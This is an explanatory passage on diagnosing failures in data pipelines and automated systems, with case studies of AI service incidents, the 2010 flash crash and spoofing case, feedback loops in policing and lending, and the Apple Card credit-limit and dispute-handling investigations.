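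Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier stage, the collection and preparation of data, by interviewing 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They introduced the term "data cascade" for a data problem that compounds as it moves downstream and causes harm later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one. The researchers blamed a culture that values work on models above work on data. Because participants could describe only failures they had eventually understood, the interviews are better evidence of how diagnosis works than of how often it fails.

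### Lineage and system maps

Lineage tools replace some of this tribal knowledge with records of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. HawkEye, a toolkit that Meta described in 2023, combines lineage with a decision tree for the engineer on call. When an important product figure drops, the engineer works backwards:

1. Find the models whose predictions worsened at the same time.
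2. Compare the drop with the dates on which new versions of those models went live.
3. Rank the inputs that could explain the change in predictions.
4. Follow the suspect input back through its sources and transformations until the statistics look normal.

HawkEye ranks the inputs in two ways. It can quickly compute which ones changed along with the predictions, but this correlation doesn't prove that an input caused the change. It also runs ablation tests, which measure how much an input matters to the model's predictions. These tests are slower, but Meta considers them stronger evidence. If the inputs look healthy, the engineer compares the model's internal weights with those of earlier versions and inspects the training data. Rolling back to an older version gives the engineer more time, but an outdated model's predictions get worse as conditions change.

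Meta reports that HawkEye cut debugging time by an order of magnitude and lets non-experts handle complex problems, but it gives no measurements that outsiders could check. The design addresses undeclared dependencies within Meta. It would have helped the nurse's bank less, because the change from gross to net income happened inside another company, which the bank's lineage records would not have covered.

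An engineer also can't tell from lineage whether the data changed because of a fault or a change in people's behaviour. According to the Stanford notes, a large share of apparent changes in the world are really internal errors, such as a missing value filled in wrongly. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of both the system and the world around it. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them offers. When the ranking of offers shifts, the map helps its user find which team's part of the system introduced the shift, then which component. If neither explains it, the user checks whether the customers have changed.

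The reasoning depends on how one quantity affects another. Suppose that customers' recorded activity falls. If the company has more young customers, and young customers are as active as they were, the change in age explains the fall. If the customers' ages have not changed, something else, such as a failed job or a new product feature, has altered the link between age and activity. To divide responsibility among several possible causes, the user can swap this week's version of each link into last week's system in different combinations and measure how much of the shift each swap reproduces. The user then combines the results using Shapley values, a method of sharing credit. This extends the table of combinations from the loan example and can handle faults that act together.

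Leest and colleagues allow the answer "cannot determine" in cases where an investigator under pressure might otherwise guess. But they had not yet tested the maps, even in a simulation. The method needs records that link individual decisions to the data behind them, and somebody has to keep the map current. It also depends on people having drawn the right connections. If a card team secretly read the loan team's scores, the map would not show that link.

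### Incidents in newer AI services

Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show ordinary software failures becoming a smaller share of the total in generative AI services. The Stanford notes had predicted that this would happen as machine learning tools matured. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the serious incidents, 49.8% showed up as poor performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and 14.5% as invalid model output.

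Detection was worse than in Microsoft's other cloud services:

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Part of the gap may close by itself, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many used monitors adapted from other products. Because people reported so many of the AI incidents, engineers often had to reassign them to a different team, which may be one reason AI incidents as a group took 72% longer to mitigate than incidents in other services. Engineers also restored service without necessarily repairing the fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Someone who inferred causes from the fixes would therefore miss many of the bugs.

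The new studies miss the same kinds of failure as the old one. Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail only severe incidents whose root cause had been fully explained, which excludes any that nobody could explain. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 severe incidents as infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine or operational failures. Its researchers used no prompts or answers, to protect customers' privacy, so they could not have discovered a wrong answer that had not already become an incident.

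Studies of bugs avoid part of this problem because they don't start from outages. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines, the programs that run language models. More than 35% of the bugs caused no crash, only symptoms such as wrong output or hanging. The article also reports another analysis in which about 40% of bugs came from misusing programming interfaces, and existing tests missed most bugs.

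Google's finding therefore probably still holds for the incidents that companies record. Failed deployments, code bugs and misused interfaces are ordinary software problems, though the figures can't be combined into a share comparable with Google's 60 of 96. But an infrastructure fault can now make a model's answers worse without stopping the service, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. Engineers can also attribute a visible error to the wrong layer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in gateways that pass requests to several AI providers, describes engineers who see a data-format error and blame the network, when the cause is a violation of the streaming protocol three layers away. The catalogue classifies failures by how easy they are to detect as well as by the layer where they start.

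## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: feedback loops between firms

Lineage records can help an engineer trace a bad input back through her own company, but they are less useful for tracing a feedback loop, because part of the loop may run outside the company. Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. A shop's recommendation model, for example, collects clicks only on the products it displays. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, one system may select the products on a web page while another selects the reviews beside them. Improving either one changes what visitors click on, which changes the data the other receives.

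The two systems in a feedback loop can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms, each with its own model for predicting share prices. A bug in one firm's model changes what that firm buys and sells. Those trades move prices, which changes what the other firm does. Neither firm could see the whole loop in its own logs.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of that in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. The program at the centre of the official account followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, but it was still part of a feedback loop between firms.

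### A sell order tied to trading volume

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. Liquidity, the supply of orders from people willing to trade near the current price, was shrinking. A mutual fund company, which later writers identify as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further falls. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares.

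At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time the company started a program that sold contracts at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to the joint report, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier programme, which took price and time into account. This time it took about 20 minutes. The selling developed as follows:

1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and sold shares, or sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This passed the selling on to the stock market.
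2. High-frequency traders hold only small positions, so they soon sold again, often to one another. In 14 seconds just before the end of the fall they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to what they held.
3. These resales counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Buyers disappeared. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

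At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of orders would move the price by more than six index points in either direction. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new price. The price steadied after the pause and then rose.

The stock market had no equivalent pause, and some of its worst trades came later. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

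No component had to malfunction for this to happen. The program sold 9% of trading volume as instructed, and the exchange's safeguard worked. But the program's design relied on the assumption that high volume means a market can absorb more selling. That is usually reasonable, but it failed when a few firms were passing the same contracts back and forth.

### The exchange's objection

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), rejected the emphasis on one customer's order. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and made more than half its sales while prices were rising.

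The figures in the joint report agree. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000, or 53%, for the recovery. The disagreement is about what to compare the order with. CME Group used the day's volume, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues used the number of contracts that short-term traders were prepared to hold. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 between them, and slower market makers never more than 1,500. The 35,000 contracts sold during the fall were about six times these two maximums combined.

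CME Group's 5% figure is still a serious objection to any explanation based on the fund alone. If other traders made more than 95% of the sales in the worst minutes, something must have multiplied the effect of the fund's order. But the exchange also had an interest in how the crash was explained. CME Group (2015) later said that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, although the joint report placed the triggering event in that market.

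### Traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues had the best records of which accounts traded with each other, covering every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they normally traded, and classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, and tested whether the pattern changed during the crash.

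The high-frequency traders' behaviour had not changed significantly as prices fell, but that of the slower market makers had. A component can contribute to a failure by behaving as usual after conditions change, so an investigator who looks only for changed behaviour would miss any part the high-frequency traders played. Shortly before the pause, these firms rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. Even on the three ordinary days, they made 55% of the sales that used up the last buy orders before a price drop, compared with 34% of all sales to existing buy orders. They usually sold just before the price fell, which is profitable for them but does not slow the fall.

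The same data support the regulators' view that the fund's order was important. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund had sold about 35,000. Without its sales, and with all other trading unchanged, the two amounts would have been almost equal. This is only a rough test, because other traders would have acted differently if the fund had stayed out. It also does not independently confirm the joint report, whose account of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of this paper.

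### Markets that came apart

Shares in one company trade on about a dozen US exchanges and on various private venues. Arbitrageurs keep the prices close together by buying where a share is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, suggest that the crash happened partly because this arbitrage broke down. Without arbitrage, a seller can reach only the buyers in one venue.

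The evidence is mainly about timing. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices on different venues diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest point, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Normally, arbitrageurs would take that profit within moments.

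Yueshen describes the fund as a victim. It made most of its sales after the breakdown, at an estimated extra cost of $98.6 million to $229.8 million (2.4% to 5.6% of the order). It may also have been a trigger, because its selling could have helped drive the arbitrageurs away. The order of events does not settle the cause, because growing stress could have separately broken the link between venues and caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence only "suggestive". Their account also differs from the joint report, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall through their normal trading. Both accounts could be right about different minutes if arbitrageurs passed the selling on until the risk became too great and then stopped.

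Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every change in the visible E-mini order book (the list of orders waiting to trade) to the nearest millisecond. They also found another possible reason for traders to withdraw. Reports of SPY trades began reaching the market late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards.

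The five-second pause came just before the new labels. Most accounts credit the pause with ending the fall, but the labels may have ended it by letting traders identify which prices to ignore, or the labels may have helped only because the pause came first. Heavy trading could also have delayed the data without the delay affecting anyone's decisions. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how trading firms' programs responded to late data, which the firms keep secret.

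A useful comparison is 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any earlier day. Prices followed a path similar to that of 6 May 2010 over the same hour of the afternoon, but there was no sudden crash. A flood of messages is therefore not enough by itself to cause one.

### The spoofing case

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of letting them trade, to mislead others about supply or demand.

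The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. Other traders could see these orders and might expect the price to fall. When the price moved, the program moved the orders too, typically within half a second, so that they were unlikely to trade. Only 90 of 19,888 such orders traded even in part. On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes, according to Hedgeweek's account of the order, and its orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book.

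The regulators' early search was poorly suited to finding this. They concentrated on the ten largest holders of contracts on each side of the market, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported at the time, and noticed a firm that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. Sarao normally finished the day holding nothing. Nor would his spoof orders appear in a record of completed trades such as the one Kirilenko and colleagues used. Each group of investigators worked with different records:

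| Investigators | Main records | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade, with the accounts involved | Orders that never traded |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The order book every 25 milliseconds, and the fund's own trades | Changes between those snapshots |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Every change in the visible order book | Who placed each order |
| CFTC, in the Sarao case | Sarao's orders and emails | The rules inside other firms' programs |

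Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016). His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash, because he did not know how other firms' programs had responded to his orders. The court order finds that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, but does not find that he caused the crash.

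Aldrich and colleagues confirm that an order imbalance built up in the hour before the crash at prices well away from the current one, where Sarao's program placed its orders. But in several days of data, they found that imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices, and they conclude that the crash would probably have happened without him. The timing also counts against a simple version of the CFTC's case, since Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. By the CFTC's figures, the E-mini typically fell by a little over one price step (about 0.025%) while the program was active, compared with about 200 steps (nearly 5%) in the final plunge.

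These averages come mostly from calmer conditions, so they can't rule out a larger effect on a day when buyers were already leaving. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs might have withdrawn in response to the imbalance, and that nobody can disprove this afterwards.

FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* objects that Sarao's spoofing did not cause the crash because he did the same thing thousands of times. That shows only that spoofing was not enough by itself. The Power Peg code sat on Knight's servers for seven years without doing harm, but it still contributed to the runaway trading.

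### The shock and the gain

Much of the disagreement disappears once the size of a shock is separated from the strength of the loop that amplifies it. Suppose that an investor sells S dollars' worth of shares. Prices fall, and some other investors have to sell because of instructions to limit their losses or because they borrowed to invest. Call the gain g, the number of dollars of further selling that each dollar sold sets off. The first sale causes gS of selling, which causes g × gS more, and so on:

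S + gS + g²S + g³S + … = S / (1 − g), as long as g is less than 1

| First sale (S) | Gain (g) | Total selling |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | $100 million |
| $100 million | 0.5 | $200 million |
| $100 million | 0.9 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 0.95 | $2 billion |
| $50 million | 0.9 | $500 million |
| $100 million | 0.8 | $500 million |

In the $1 billion case, both the first sale and the gain pass the counterfactual test, because nothing would happen without the first sale, and without the gain there would be only an ordinary sale of $100 million that few people would notice. The blame can't be split into $100 million for the first seller and $900 million for the loop, because the $900 million also depends on the first sale. The last two rows show that halving the sale has the same effect as lowering the gain from 0.9 to 0.8.

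Shapley values, the method Leest and colleagues use to share credit, would still divide it between the first sale and the gain. The first sale adds $100 million without the gain and $1 billion with it, an average of $550 million. The gain adds nothing without the sale and $900 million with it, an average of $450 million. These shares add up to $1 billion, but they depend on a rule that splits a joint effect equally. A different rule would give different shares, and no one could tell from the market's records which was correct.

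Under this formula, the fund's small share of sales doesn't rule it out as a cause. With a gain of 0.95, the first seller makes only 5% of the sales, but the rest wouldn't happen without that seller. A trader of Sarao's size could also matter if he raised the gain slightly when it was already high. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles total sales, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 adds only about 6%.

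The fund's program shows how a harmless-looking rule can produce a gain. If every contract it sold changed hands ten times within a minute, each would create ten contracts of volume, and the program would sell 9% of that, or 0.9 of a contract, in the next minute. If each changed hands twelve times, the program would sell 1.08 contracts. With a gain above 1, each round of selling is larger than the one before until the order runs out or something else stops it. The fund's order could not exceed 75,000 contracts, so this loop made the fund sell faster but did not increase the total it sold.

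The formula assumes a single, constant gain, which no real market has, and it ignores the buyers that falling prices eventually attract. But it helps explain how the rival accounts fit together. The regulators identified the most likely first sale. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how little inventory the intermediaries would hold, and Menkveld and Yueshen described one reason why buyers in one market could not reach sellers in another. Both conditions would raise the gain. In *Crash Cart*, a statement issued on the day the joint report appeared, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit". The accounts still disagree about whether the crash would have happened without Sarao's orders, and the surviving records can't settle that with certainty.

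For repair, knowing what can be changed often matters more than knowing what started the crash. Regulators cannot stop investors from making large sales, and the next crash will probably start with a different seller, but regulators can reduce how much the feedback between firms amplifies a sale. CME Group asked for trading pauses in every market and for an end to "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy shares for as little as a penny, which had made some of the most absurd trades possible. Like a limit on Knight's positions, a pause works without anyone having to find the trigger first.

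### Direct loops in policing and lending

The flash crash was obvious, but a direct feedback loop can leave a model wrong for years with no visible failure, because the model's decisions determine which of its mistakes people discover.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) studies systems that send police to wherever past records predict the most crime. It models such a system as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the police to the matching neighbourhood. If the police discover a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

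Suppose the urn holds six balls for Northside and four for Southside because the police used to patrol Northside more. The two are equally safe, and a visit to either uncovers a crime half the time. On an average day, Northside gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 balls and Southside gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The new records therefore arrive in the ratio 60 to 40, which seems to confirm the old ones. An analyst who checked the predictions against the new records would find them accurate.

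A small real difference makes this worse. If visits uncover a crime 55% of the time in Northside and 50% in Southside, a fair division of patrols would be about 52 to 48, but Northside's share of the urn keeps growing until almost every patrol goes there.

Ensign and colleagues found a repair that changes only the data going into the prediction program. The police leave some of their discoveries out of the data, and leave out a larger share from the neighbourhood they visit more. In the example with equal crime, they would keep 40% of Northside's discoveries and 60% of Southside's. Each neighbourhood would then gain 0.12 balls a day on average, and the urn would drift towards an even split. The repair works only if somebody has recorded how likely the police were to visit each place. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it. The paper's evidence is mathematics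 and simulation, so it shows that such a loop can arise but does not establish how far any real police force has been misled.

Lenders have a similar problem, since they see repayments only from people they approve. Suppose the invented bank's model estimates a 10% risk of default for a group of self-employed applicants whose real risk is 5%. The bank refuses anyone above 8%, so when it retrains the model, it has no repayments from this group that could correct the estimate. If the model instead estimates 5% for a group whose real risk is 10%, the bank lends to them, sees more defaults than it expected, and the next version of the model improves. Over time, the bank corrects the errors that lose it money, but not those that make it refuse applicants it should have approved.

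Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a model's decisions, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. The bank could approve 100 self-employed applicants at random. About ten will default if the model is right, and about five if the true risk is 5%. This test is affordable but not very conclusive, because a group with a real risk of 10% would produce five or fewer defaults about 6% of the time. The bank would also have to wait years for the loans to run their course. Until then, an investigator can show that the bank's records are consistent with a fair model, but the records would look much the same if the model were unfair to the people it refused.

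## Apple Card: one product, two companies, two investigations

In 2019, customers accused the lender behind the new Apple Card of giving women much lower credit limits than their husbands, and New York's financial regulator tested the lender's decisions for bias. A federal regulator later investigated the same card because nobody had looked into charges that tens of thousands of customers had disputed. The first investigation required little beyond one company's data, while the second concerned what two companies had failed to pass to each other.

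### Who did what

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs agreed in December 2017 to offer the card together, and launched it in the United States on 20 August 2019. Apple designed the advertisements and the iPhone screens where customers manage their accounts. Goldman lent the money, decided who got a card, set credit limits, ran customer service and investigated disputed charges. Customers had little reason to know about this division of work. Advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the main source on the first investigation.

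For some months after the launch, Apple also supplied data for credit decisions. Applicants with little or no credit history, whom Goldman would otherwise have refused, could let Apple send the bank a record of their Apple purchases and payment methods. Goldman gave some of them limits of up to $2,500, but ended the scheme when it concluded that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. That removed the kind of underused data dependency that Sculley and colleagues warn about.

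### The complaints about credit limits

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most of their property. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's and that it was hard to reach a human for a correction, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

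Within days Goldman reviewed the files again and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal. The Department's report does not explain what Goldman found in the second review. Goldman may have discovered a mistake in each file, or it may only have wanted the bad publicity to stop, so an investigator can infer little from the increases about why the original limits were lower.

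The New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records and answers from both companies, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the launch to the first complaints. It looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately judging women and men by different standards. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal results. The Department found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. (The federal consumer regulator has since rolled back its own fair lending rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, so these tests from 2021 are not a guide to current federal law.)

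To look for disparate impact, the Department used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + d × woman

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so d is the average difference in limit between women and men who have the same score and income. If d is close to zero, the lender gives similar women and men similar limits. The Department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It did not publish the factors it held constant, its estimates or their margins of error, so readers can't tell how large a gap the test could have missed.

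### What the regression could not diagnose

A regression can put d at zero even when women get much less credit overall. Suppose that a lender set limits purely by whether applicants had a mortgage in their own name:

| | Limit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage in own name | $10,000 | 600 | 300 |
| No mortgage in own name | $4,000 | 400 | 700 |
| Average limit | | $7,600 | $5,800 |

The average woman gets $1,800 less, but d is zero once the regression takes mortgages into account. Whether the policy is fair depends partly on why fewer women have mortgages in their own names, and the lender's data can't show that. The Department recognised this problem and warned that even lawful credit scoring can carry past discrimination forward. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

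The regression reveals even less about a single decision. If a clerical error cut one woman's limit from $10,000 to $500, the average for 1,000 women would fall by only $9.50. Errors that affected men and women equally would leave d at zero no matter how many there were, and such errors may be common. The Department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report in which 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, about 20,000 of the 400,000 New York applicants would have had such an error in their credit reports. Goldman's model could have set the wrong limits for these applicants because of the incorrect data, even if it treated them all consistently.

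To investigate an individual complaint, an analyst could replace items in the wife's file with her husband's, one at a time, and rerun the model after each change. The analyst might start with the credit score, then the mortgage, then the number of cards. The item or combination that raised her limit would explain the difference. Changing only the applicant's sex would prove nothing if the model did not use sex as an input, because the limit would stay the same even if other inputs stood in for sex.

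The Department's report mentions no such reruns. The Department asked Goldman to explain its decision for each person who had complained of discrimination. Goldman named factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and the Department judged the decisions consistent with the bank's policy. This is reasonable evidence that Goldman followed its own rules, but weaker evidence about why one woman got a twentieth of her husband's limit.

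### Reasons owed to applicants

The two women had no legal right to an explanation, because the law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for approving a low limit. Goldman could explain its decisions to a regulator while its customers were not told the reasons, and the New York State Department of Financial Services treated this as a failing separate from discrimination. It concluded that a quicker appeals process would have reduced the confusion, and that Goldman, in the rush to launch, seemed unprepared for a model whose results might surprise people.

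In response, the companies published a web page about how Goldman sets credit terms, and in June 2020 they started a programme that gave some refused applicants steps to qualify for the card. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

Reasons also help with diagnosis, because applicants often know something that the lender doesn't. The nurse in the loan example could have spotted the fault at once if the bank's notice had given "income of €2,500 a month" as the reason. A general list of factors helps much less, because an applicant can't learn from it which figure in her file was wrong. Apple still tells applicants that Goldman considers their credit score, credit report and stated income, and adds that the list is incomplete.

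### Disputes that never arrived

The second failure had been under way for nine months when the Department published its report in March 2021. The Department had asked about credit decisions, which would not have revealed it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described the failure in two settlements reached on 23 October 2024, a *Consent Order* (2024) with Apple and a *Consent Order* (2024) with Goldman.

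A customer who wanted to dispute a charge went through these steps:

1. She selected the charge in Apple's Wallet app, tapped "Report an Issue" and chose the type of problem.
2. Apple's Messages app opened with a message already written, and she pressed send.
3. From 25 June 2020, for certain types of problem, she received a link to a second form under the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction."
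4. If she completed it, Apple passed the dispute to Goldman to investigate.

If she didn't complete the second form, Apple sent Goldman nothing, and neither company contacted her again. This happened tens of thousands of times.

The two companies' documents and software used different definitions of a dispute. Goldman's customer agreement and the monthly statements told customers they could contact the bank through Messages, so the CFPB found that the message in step 2 could already be a legal notice of a billing error. A lender has 30 days to acknowledge such a notice and two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve it. Apple's software treated the same message as an unfinished form. The nurse's loan failed in a similar way, because two companies used the word "income" for different figures.

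The CFPB rejected the reasoning that customers were to blame for not filling in the form, because neither company had warned them that nobody would investigate their disputes without it. Filling in the form passes the counterfactual test, since each dispute would then have gone through. Forwarding the customer's first message with or without the form also passes, and would have fixed the problem for everyone. Some customers waited a long time for refunds. Goldman also reported some of them to credit bureaus over the disputed amounts before anyone had reviewed the disputes, which may have made it harder for them to borrow elsewhere.

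Goldman often mishandled the disputes that did reach it, too. The CFPB found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 resolution letters on time or at all. In tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use, it held customers liable for the disputed amounts without a reasonable investigation. CNBC's *Apple Card’s rapid growth, outside vendors blamed for mishaps*, which relies on unnamed insiders, attributes much of the trouble to more disputes than Goldman had expected. CNBC adds, in a passage quoted by Skinner (2022), that the bank had automated the logging of disputes but done less to streamline resolving them. According to AppleInsider, one insider complained of getting no credit for a seamless front end but admitted to "some failures on the back end".

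### The warnings before launch

Goldman's directors had some warning. Presentations before the launch mentioned "tight timelines", the bank's first large-scale use of an outside call centre, and the chance that customers would arrive faster than for earlier cards. On 16 August 2019, four days before the launch, a presentation to the board on an outside readiness review listed "no significant impediments to launch", but described the disputes system as "not fully ready" because of technological issues.

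The contract set a target date of 1 March 2019 and let Apple seek $25 million for each 90 days of delay that Goldman caused. By 20 August the card was 172 days late. If the count started at the target date, the second 90-day period would have ended on 28 August. The orders do not reveal who caused the delay or whether Apple asked for any money.

In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, Chopra told reporters that Goldman's board knew of the problems and went ahead because of this clause. The published findings support a weaker claim. They establish that the clause existed and that the board knew about the disputes system, but they don't quote any director weighing the clause against the problems, and the same presentation also included reassurances.

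The warning also does not explain the missing disputes. It concerned Goldman's system in August 2019, and the disputes went missing because of a form that Apple proposed, designed and added ten months later. A later launch might have prevented many of Goldman's late letters, but probably not the missing disputes, unless Apple added the form to help a struggling disputes team. The orders do not give Apple's reasons for adding it.

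### The date of discovery

Neither order identifies who discovered the missing disputes, or how. The CFPB dates the failure from 25 June 2020 "through at least July 31, 2021", a period of 13 months. The end date is hard to interpret because the CFPB gives the same one for the monthly statements that invited customers to use Messages. Apple may have corrected its software then, or the wording of the statements may have changed so that an abandoned message no longer counted as a legal notice.

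An Apple spokesperson said in an email quoted by Banking Dive that the company had learned of "these inadvertent issues years ago" and had worked with Goldman to fix them quickly and help the customers. The statement is consistent with a discovery in 2021 but does not establish that date. Goldman disclosed in 2022 that the CFPB was investigating how the bank resolved billing errors.

Apple also said it "strongly disagrees" with the CFPB's account of its conduct. A Goldman spokesperson said the bank had worked hard on "certain technological and operational challenges" after the launch and had already handled them with the affected customers. Both companies consented to the orders without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the CFPB's account.

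### Counting on both sides

Accountants find this kind of failure through reconciliation, in which they compare two separate records of the same transactions and explain every difference. Knight had no such check on its router, which sent out too many orders. The Apple Card failure was the opposite kind, because too few disputes passed from Apple to Goldman.

Suppose that one week's records looked like this (the numbers are invented):

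| Event | Record holder | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sends the first message | Apple | 10,000 |
| Customer completes every form requested | Apple | 9,400 |
| Apple sends the dispute to Goldman | Apple | 9,400 |
| Goldman receives the dispute | Goldman | 9,400 |
| Goldman opens an investigation | Goldman | 9,400 |

Apple's staff can see that they forwarded every completed dispute, and Goldman's staff can see that they opened an investigation into every dispute they received. The number Apple sent also matches the number Goldman received. The 600 missing disputes appear only when someone compares the first row with the last. Apple has the first number, but its staff could easily take the shortfall for ordinary abandoned forms. Goldman is responsible for meeting the legal deadlines, but it can't apply them to disputes it never received.

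The lost disputes would not have worsened Goldman's punctuality figures, because disputes that never reached Goldman could not be counted as late. Goldman's actual figures were already bad for other reasons, and its staff might have welcomed a fall in new disputes.

Each dispute needs a reference number that both companies use from the moment the customer presses send, because comparing totals would miss 50 lost disputes offset by 50 duplicates. The companies also need a limit on how long a number can go unmatched. They can also send test disputes through the system, including some where the tester stops after the first message, as many customers did. Such a test could have found the gap on the day Apple introduced the second form, while a test that completed both forms would have missed it.

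The same kind of check works on published totals. The CFPB counts about 167,000 disputes for which Goldman missed the deadline for at least one of the two letters. Since 157,000 + 145,000 − 167,000 = 135,000, Goldman must have missed both deadlines for about 135,000. But the CFPB reports in its order that Goldman failed to send both letters for 124,000. That figure may exclude letters sent late, but the CFPB doesn't explain the difference there.

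Reconciliation would have missed another fault in the same case. Customers could pay for some Apple devices in interest-free instalments, but only if they chose that option at checkout. Until at least July 2020, Apple's website did not show the option to anyone using a browser other than Apple's Safari, or using Safari in private mode. Apple had no instalment plans to send Goldman for these purchases, so the two companies' counts would have matched. To find the fault, an investigator would have had to compare groups of customers and notice that nobody using other browsers chose instalments. The tens of thousands of customer complaints about enrolment were a good reason to make that comparison.

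### What remains of the orders

The CFPB ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty and Goldman to pay $45 million, plus at least $19.8 million to customers. The agency had authority over Apple because Apple counted as a "service provider" to a bank. Apple's order required it to forward every dispute, test any material change to the process beforehand, and help the CFPB trace each customer whose dispute had gone missing. Neither order explicitly required the two companies to compare their dispute counts.

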